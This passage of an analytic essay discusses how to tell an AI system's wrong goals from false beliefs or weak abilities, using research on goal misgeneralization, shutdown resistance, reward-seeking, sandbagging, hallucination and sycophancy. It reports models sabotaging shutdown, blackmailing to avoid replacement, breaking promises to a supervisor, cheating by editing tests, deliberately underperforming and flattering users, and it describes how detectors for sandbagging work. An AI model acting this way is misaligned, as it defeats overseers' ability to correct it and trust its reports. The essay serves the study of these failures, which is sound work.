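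The assumption can also be wrong. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5 which costs to use, its fitted cost ratios sometimes moved in the wrong direction. GPT-5 may have failed to apply the instructions, so these shifts don't show that it was working against its own goals.

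## How can a wrong objective be told apart from a false belief or a lack of ability?

An experimenter can change one possible cause of an AI system's errors and see whether they go away. This can separate explanations that predict the same behaviour, which more observation can't do. Suppose a travel assistant keeps booking flights that cost more than necessary. It may favour airlines that pay its operator a commission, it may have out-of-date prices, or it may be bad at adding baggage fees to fares. If its prices are out of date, giving it today's prices should fix the errors. If it is bad at the arithmetic, doing the sums for it should help. If it favours airlines that pay commission, neither change should make much difference, but abolishing the commission and telling the assistant so should.

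It is hard to change only one thing. For example, when Yamin and colleagues gave language models more accurate probabilities, the models also became less willing to defer. Good experiments therefore include comparisons that would reveal such side effects.

### Moving the goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place.

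The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often going straight past the coin. If it had lost its skills, it would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than its training objective.

The share of coins the agent collected doesn't reliably show what it was pursuing, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The trained agent may have got more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it anyway. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than such an agent would,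 so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

The objectives "run to the right" and "run to the wall" also predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept running right every time.

The agent had an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. An auditor who had looked only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

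Moving the coin shows that the agent could still run and jump, but it doesn't completely rule out a false belief. The agent might have been looking for coins and failed to recognize one in an unfamiliar place. Another of their experiments makes this kind of explanation less likely. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had no trouble recognizing chests, though it may have acted as if more of them were coming.

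More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. The original failure therefore wasn't due to a limit on what such an agent could learn.

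Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether a failure looks goal-directed at all. They compared two explanations for a path $\tau$ through a grid. In one, an agent is heading for some square, with occasional slips. In the other, a "device" follows a fixed rule that responds only to what is directly in front of it. The probability of the path under the first explanation is an average over possible goals $R$,

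$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each goal. The probability under the second is a similar average over fixed rules.

For paths that led to the goal's old location, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the agent explanation made such a path about 8 million times more probable. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

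### Changing the instructions

Language models take many of their goals from instructions, so an experimenter can change a goal by rewriting a sentence. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested whether unclear instructions could explain the sabotage.

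In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of easy maths problems, which it fetched one at a time with a command. The third problem came with a message that using the command again would shut the model down. If it obeyed, it couldn't hand in its answers. Each version was run 1,000 times.

| Instructions | Time of shutdown | Complied immediately |
|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | During the task | 7% |
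| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | During the task | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | During the task | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | During the task | 100% |
| No statement of priority | After the task | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the model's resistance, because any other action counted as non-compliance, including handing in its answers early. The model was able to comply, since it did so every time once the wording made clear which instruction took priority. If a strong drive for self-preservation had caused the resistance, the model should still have resisted under the clearer wording, and also when the shutdown came after the task.

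The model's written reasoning suggests that it was trying to finish the task or save its progress. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from a false belief about what the user wanted.

The experiment was less suited to detecting a weak preference for survival. With no refusals in 1,000 runs, the true refusal rate is probably below 0.3%. But the researchers added the threat of replacement only to the instructions that had already produced full compliance. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test, because even a mild preference could have lowered that figure. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that such a preference may exist but say this environment is too noisy to measure it.

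The clearer wording didn't work everywhere. Palisade's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, compared several wordings and found that clearer ones reduced the resistance without ending it. The strongest said that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment and found it less effective than their own, which also told the model to keep using the command.

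Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. It reports that several models still sometimes subverted the shutdown, and that the wording and position of the instruction made a large difference. It too describes the models as trying to complete the task.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that this explanation isn't very reassuring, because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task and a model could work this out afresh each time it received a new goal. Another participant replied that a goal from a prompt is much easier to control than one that a model carries from task to task. The experiment supports the view that the goal came from the prompt, but only in this environment. A different commenter pointed to an experiment by Anthropic in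 which most models blackmailed someone to avoid replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same goals as they did. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation and doubt that the situation was real.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

During reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores a model's outputs. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to please the grader will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

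The researchers trained models on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because capable models may recognize this as a test and give the answer they think the evaluator wants.

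Changing beliefs about the grader alone didn't work. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style could infer that users liked it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers therefore gave the grader and the users opposite preferences. In one copy of the model, they instilled the belief that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In another copy, they reversed the two. If $R$ is the share of programs that mostly use double quotes, the measure is

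$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader prefers double}}-\operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader prefers single}},$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R=\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A general habit of using double quotes raises both terms and largely cancels out.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues think they trained this version less thoroughly, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but an auditor who didn't know how the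 version had been trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

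In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping its word and completing a coding task. In one copy of the test, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed. The table shows how often each model broke its promise.

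| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the beliefs changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents about completing tasks didn't teach it to cheat. Believing that the grader wanted honesty mostly stopped it from cheating, which shows that it was able to keep its promise.

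The later versions might have absorbed the documents better. The small gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and leadership will show no gap however well it learns their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend.

They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. For one style preference, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. Because someone else had trained these models, the results are stronger evidence that the method measures something real.

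A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to absorb the documents or to recall them during the task. The researchers had to adjust their documents extensively to get reliable results. A positive gap also doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. It may pursue approval for its own sake or to keep some other goal from being changed.

### Repeating the task

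Giving a model the same task many times separates errors that recur from errors that vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from their average. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

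$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i},$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. It is 0 if the model repeats the same errors every time and approaches 1 if its errors are pure scatter.

The simplest version treats each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and uses squared distances. If the right answer is A, four models might give these results:

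| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on KL divergence, but found similar patterns with squared distances. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more scattered on questions that took more reasoning, and in runs where a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same question.

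Model size had a less consistent effect. Errors from larger Qwen3 models were less scattered on easy questions, but equally or more scattered on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

The last row of the table shows why scatter isn't good evidence that a model has no goal. That model makes the same mistake every time it errs, but its error-incoherence is 0.9 because it errs only 10% of the time. When a model only ever gives one wrong answer, this version of the measure equals the share of answers it gets right. A model that deliberately sabotaged one task in ten, always in the same way, would get the same score.

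RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes a related objection. A very capable system could make tiny errors that consist almost entirely of variance and still be very good at pursuing a goal that people don't want. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Hägele and colleagues also revised their online summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

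*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another possible reason why answers scatter more after longer reasoning, which is that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. The extra scatter would then come more from the questions than from the models.

Consistent errors don't establish a wrong goal either, because a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time. Apparent errors can also be scoring mistakes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 61 cases in which an AI agent behaved consistently on a hard task. The scoring program marked 52 of them wrong, but about 30% of those 52 answers were correct and just worded differently from the expected ones.

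An auditor can learn more by combining repetition with other changes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes rerunning the cases a model failed, with the important information repeated just before the model has to decide. If that fixes the error, the model had probably lost track of information it already had. For the remaining failures, the experimenter would give the model a way to ask for more information. The post attributes any errors that still remain to the model's values, but they could also come from a lack of ability. An experimenter could check this by testing whether the model can do the same task when its values aren't at stake.

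### Scores below chance

A model may also get things wrong on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and warned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse with the warning than without it, which a lack of ability can't explain, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

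Sometimes a single set of answers is enough to rule out ignorance. Someone who guesses on 100 two-choice questions should get about 50 right. The probability of getting 35 or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{35}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{100}\approx 0.002.$$

A score that low suggests that the answers contain information about which options are right. For example, a person who knew 30 of the answers, deliberately got those wrong and guessed the other 70 would score about 35.

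Psychologists use this reasoning to detect feigned impairment. In *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, Tsuji (2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than 10 times in a row, and the chance of guessing wrong 10 times in a row is about 0.1%. But an average score doesn't show that someone is honest. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) point out in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that many people who fake an impairment answer at random, and that the test misses them.

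A score below chance can also have an innocent explanation. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, mentions technical and procedural errors as possible causes, along with faking. If someone reversed two-thirds of the labels in an answer key, a model that was 95% accurate would score 35%. A model that had learned common misconceptions about 30 of the questions and guessed on the rest would also score about 35%. And if an auditor tested 1,000 models that were all guessing, about two would score 35% or lower by chance.

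An auditor can check the answer key by hand and run the test again with new questions. The auditor can also tell a misconception from deliberate failure by removing any reason the model has to fail. If the model believes the incentive is gone, deliberate errors should disappear, but those caused by a misconception should remain.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small language models score below chance when told to underperform. He gave three models questions with ten options in four subjects, so guessing would get 10% right. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below that level, and the lowest score was 15.6%. When he told the models to choose the least likely answer instead, two of them scored as low as 2.4% and 3%. These two could therefore avoid right answers, but an instruction to underperform didn't make them do so.

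Two of the models had largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it mainly by choosing options in the middle of the list. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), moved the options to different positions. Llama chose option E about half the time in both versions, although the text beside that letter had changed. But it picked the same letter for a given question in both versions only 37% of the time.

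After the options had moved, Llama got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was at E, compared with 38% overall when it was trying to answer honestly. When the correct answer was at A, it got only 4% right. On a test where most of the right answers were at A, it would therefore have scored below chance even without recognizing any of them. Shuffling the options keeps an auditor from mistaking such a score for evidence that the model recognized the right answers and avoided them.

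Sandbagging can also be detectable when a model scores above chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. An AI model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones doesn't fit the expected pattern. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a test for this mismatch caught at least 90% of cases in which models underperformed only on certain topics or after a trigger. It caught only 35% of cases in which they underperformed on everything, because those models looked like weaker ones.

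Comparing a model's current ability with its past results on 40 questions caught 84% of these uniform cases. The comparison requires a trustworthy earlier record. It also can't show whether a drop was deliberate, because a model that had become worse after an update would fail it too.

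## Do a language model's errors reflect how it was trained?

Researchers have traced some errors of language models to known parts of training, so we can check whether an auditor could have inferred those parts from the errors alone. Language models do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, partly because they are trained to predict the next word. They guess when they don't know, partly because of how tests are scored, and they flatter their users, partly because of people's ratings.

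Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If $x$ is a text from the collection and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives it, the training loss is

$$E[-\log \hat p(x)],$$

which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each text occurs. In *post-training*, developers then adjust the base model to follow instructions and give useful answers, partly through reinforcement learning.

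### Unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted that the first stage of training would make language models do worse when the correct answer is an improbable text, even on tasks where its probability is irrelevant.

One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Models also counted more accurately when the right answer was a number that often appears in text, such as 30, than when it was a less common one, such as 29.

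McCoy and colleagues predicted the pattern of errors from the training, so their results are good evidence that next-word prediction contributed to it. An auditor who knew only the errors would find it harder to infer the objective. Suppose a model has decoded most of a message but is unsure about one word. The letters favour an odd word over an ordinary one by 4 to 1, but the ordinary word is 20 times as common in that position, so overall it is 5 times as likely. A decoder whose only objective was to minimize mistakes would also choose the ordinary word, provided it used word frequencies from normal text.

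The errors therefore suggest that the model has learned which texts are common, but not that it is trying to produce common text. Telling the model that the messages consist of random words would help to test whether it is. If it was using word frequencies as evidence, it should stop relying on them, whereas a model with a fixed habit of favoring common words would continue.

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. But it still did better on likely answers and common tasks, and it needed less written reasoning for them. These models are long out of date, so the results are little guide to the accuracy of current ones, but they show that the effects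 of an early training objective can survive later training on a different one. There may have been no single objective behind o1's errors for an auditor to find.

Other counting mistakes have a simpler cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is one. By the economists' method, ten errors in the same direction would suggest that the model's objective penalized undercounting much more than overcounting. A more likely explanation is that language models receive words as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the mistake mainly to a lack of ability.

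### Guessing instead of abstaining

When a language model lacks the information to answer a question, it can output "I don't know" or a made-up but plausible answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of training encourage hallucinations.

Their argument about base models starts from the fact that a model that produces statements can also judge them. Someone could count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. If this procedure often misjudges statements, the model must also produce false ones. When there are many more plausible false statements than true ones, and the model's probabilities are roughly sound, Kalai and colleagues prove that

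$$\text{rate of false statements} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misjudged statements}.$$

A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, for example, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true. These errors are a side effect of matching the text, so an auditor would be wrong to take them as a sign that developers had rewarded falsehoods.

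Post-training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but that depends on how developers score its answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's confidence in its answer is $p$, it can expect to earn $p-(1-p)\lambda$ by giving it. Answering is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is another form of the threshold rule for medical screening. If a model answers only when its confidence is above 75%, the implied penalty for a wrong answer is 3 times the reward for a right one. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A 90% threshold implies a penalty of 9 times the reward.

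If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A developer who trains or selects models to do well on these tests will tend to get models that guess. The survey doesn't show how much any particular developer relied on the tests.

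A model's behaviour alone doesn't reveal the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. If a right answer earned one point and abstaining earned none, and the model thought each date had a 1 in 365 chance of being right, answering would have made sense only if a wrong answer lost less than 1/364 of a point. But the model may have been much too confident, or it may have ignored the instruction. Its changing answers make one fixed false belief unlikely, but they don't rule out either explanation.

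### Why a guessing rate is not a threshold

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses its AA-Omniscience test of factual questions to measure how often models guess when they don't know the answer. A model's "hallucination rate" is the number of questions it guessed wrong divided by the number it didn't answer correctly. In one set of results, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but did not have one of the three lowest hallucination rates.

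MiniCPM5-1B may penalize wrong answers more than the other models do, but the rates also depend on what each model has learned and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose three models each receive 1,000 questions and share a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, so for all of them the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one.

| Model | Chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Guessing rate |
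|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound confidence | 90% on half the questions, 10% on the rest | 450 | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| B, sound confidence | 60% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 300 | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| C, overconfident | Same as A, but thinks the 10% is 60% | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% |

Model B guesses three times as often as model A because more of its knowledge is uncertain. Model C answers every question because it is overconfident. The penalty for a wrong answer is the same for all three models, but someone who inferred it from the last column would get three different values.

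Model A would answer the same questions with any threshold between 10% and 90%, so the implied penalty could be from about 0.1 to 9 points. Only questions near the threshold would narrow this range, as with the screening programs.

A model could get a rate as low as MiniCPM5-1B's by declining almost every question, which would make it cautious but not very useful. A rate that low might mean that the model acts as if wrong answers carry a large penalty, or that its confidence is so low that even a small penalty stops it from answering.

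An analyst who knows a model's accuracy can still set an upper limit on the penalty it acts on. Suppose a model gets 60% of all questions right and has a guessing rate of 59%. It then gets 23.6% wrong and declines 16.4%, so it is right on about 72% of the questions it answers. If its confidence is sound, its threshold can't be higher than 72%, because its confidence in every answer it gives must be at or above the threshold. The penalty is therefore at most about 2.5 points. With the same accuracy and a guessing rate of 4%, the limit would be about 37 points. The second model could be acting on a much larger penalty than the first, but it might not be, because neither figure sets a lower limit.

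These limits fail if the model is overconfident, and post-training can make a model overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Post-training can therefore increase guessing by lowering the threshold, raising the model's confidence, or both.

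Maximizing the score on a test with no penalty for wrong answers is an easier objective to rule out. A model with only that objective would never abstain, since even a tiny chance of being right is better than none. MiniCPM5-1B had a guessing rate of 1%, meaning it abstained on about 99% of the questions it didn't get right. Unless it estimated its chance of being right on those questions as zero, it wasn't simply maximizing that score.

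Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, mainly to give models a reason to abstain. An auditor could also use this method by asking the same questions with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, for which the ideal confidence thresholds for answering are 50%, 75% and 90%. If a model abstains more as the penalty rises, and its remaining answers are accurate enough to meet each threshold, its usual guessing probably reflects the default penalty it applies when none is stated. If it abstains whenever its stated confidence is below the threshold but still gets too many answers wrong, it is overconfident. If changing the penalty has no effect, the model may be unable to interpret the instruction, or it may tend to answer regardless of the penalty.

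### Flattery and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

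OpenAI says it had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly admits to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

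Earlier research had made this explanation plausible. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed the human comparisons that developers use to train reward models, and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. A model that learns from such comparisons can become sycophantic even if everyone involved is trying to reward good answers.

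In this case, the stated objective and the training objective differed unusually clearly. OpenAI's published guidelines discourage sycophancy, but part of the reward encouraged it. The company's usual checks did not expose the conflict. Automated test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but such a trial is a poor way to detect sycophancy because users can like a sycophantic model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

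People who compared the model before and after the update could tell that something in the update caused the flattery. They couldn't tell whether the thumbs-up signal was responsible, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the signal to see whether the flattery went away.

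### Flattery that nobody rewarded

A model can also learn to agree with users when its reward depends only on being right. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In all but one version of the experiment, each prompt included a hint, in which the user passed on somebody else's suggested answer. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. The researchers rewarded correct answers whether or not the model had followed the hint.

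They then tested the models on 512 questions, giving each question two different wrong hints. If a model chose a wrong answer more often when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested something else, it was following the hint rather than just making an arithmetic mistake. The models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The hints made almost no difference to the other models.

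The questions had four options and the hints were right half the time, so a model that couldn't do the arithmetic would be right 25% of the time by guessing and 50% of the time by following the hints. Following them made sense for a weak model, even though it could have received more reward by learning arithmetic. An auditor who saw only the finished model might conclude that its developers had rewarded agreement, when they had never measured agreement.

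Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. A trait that earns nothing itself becomes more common because it tends to occur in responses that do earn a reward. They describe the process with the *Price equation*, which biologists use to study natural selection. Let $s$ be how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before it. The average level of the trait was $E[s]$ before the step and is $E[\omega s]$ after it. Because the average of $\omega$ is 1, the change is

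$$\Delta T = E[\omega s]-E[\omega]\,E[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

The trait becomes more common if the responses that show it are, on average, the ones that training makes more likely.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user. Of the responses that agree, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of those that disagree. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.1 and of each incorrect one by 0.9. On average, the agreeing responses become 1.02 times as likely and the disagreeing ones 0.98 times as likely. Agreement rises from 50% to 51% in one step, although the reward depends only on correctness. Over many such steps, the model can develop a strong tendency to agree with the user.

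In the hint experiment, the sum of these covariances over all of training matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means always following the hint. The equation is true by definition for traits like this one, so the match mainly shows that the researchers could estimate the covariances accurately from samples. They note that the method explains changes between saved versions of a model but doesn't forecast them. It also requires the model's probabilities before and after each step, which usually only the developer has.

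Outsiders can still test whether a model agrees with users to win approval or because it treats what they say as evidence, by varying who makes a suggestion and how reliable that person is. A model that agrees to win approval should favor the user's own opinion over a stranger's, while one that relies on hints should follow whoever is more likely to be right. GPT-4o's flattery also included encouraging people's anger and impulsive plans, where there is often no correct answer for the user to hint at. Such errors fit a reward for pleasing people better than a reward for accuracy, although a habit of agreeing that began with factual questions could have spread to other conversations.

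### Which traits does training favour?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues aim to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with measurements, so that developers can address the causes of unwanted traits. They tested the framework on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning.

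Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which uses a separate toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A model can try to work out what the grader rewards in any task, whereas a narrower habit may help in only one.

A simplified example shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose each successful training step multiplies the odds of the strategy behind it by 1.1. After 100 steps in one environment, a habit that works only there and a general strategy of seeking reward could both become about 14,000 times as likely, so whichever was more common at the start would stay ahead. If the 100 steps are instead spread over 100 environments, each with its own useful habit, each habit is reinforced only once, while the general strategy can still gain from every step. Even if the general strategy started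 out a thousand times less common than each habit, it would end up about 12 times as common.

In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. In real training, however, strategies overlap, and a general strategy may work less well in each environment than a specialized one.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In the contrastive-belief tests on o3, later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

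A model that reliably earns a high reward may be pursuing something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several related motivations that training could favour equally. For example, a model that optimized for a high score and one that optimized for continued use by its developers might both do whatever earned a reward during training. Their errors would differ only when those aims conflicted, such as when cheating on a task would raise the score but lead the developers to withdraw the model.

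## What do a system's errors say about the people who run it?

An operator's aim passes through several steps before it affects anyone. Somebody turns the aim into a target that a model can predict, developers train the model, somebody sets a cutoff for acting on its output, and staff or software act on the result. The Federal Reserve handled every step itself when it forecast inflation and set interest rates, but different organisations often control different parts of an AI system.

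Suppose a hospital uses a model to offer extra care to its sickest patients, and very few rural patients receive any. The cause could lie at any step.

| Step | Possible cause | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The hospital would rather not spend money on rural patients | Internal records, and what the hospital does once it knows about the gap |
| Target | The model predicts hospital visits, and rural patients make fewer because they live far away | Whether equally sick patients make equally many visits |
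| Model | The training data include few rural patients | Whether the model predicts visits less accurately for rural patients |
| Cutoff | The program has few places, and many rural patients score just below the cutoff | Who would qualify at a lower cutoff |
| Deployment | Invitations go to out-of-date addresses | Whether the patients selected are the ones who enrol |

The gap could be a choice the hospital knowingly made, an oversight a simple check would have caught, or an accident nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Enrolment figures alone can't show which it was.

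### Predicting costs instead of illness

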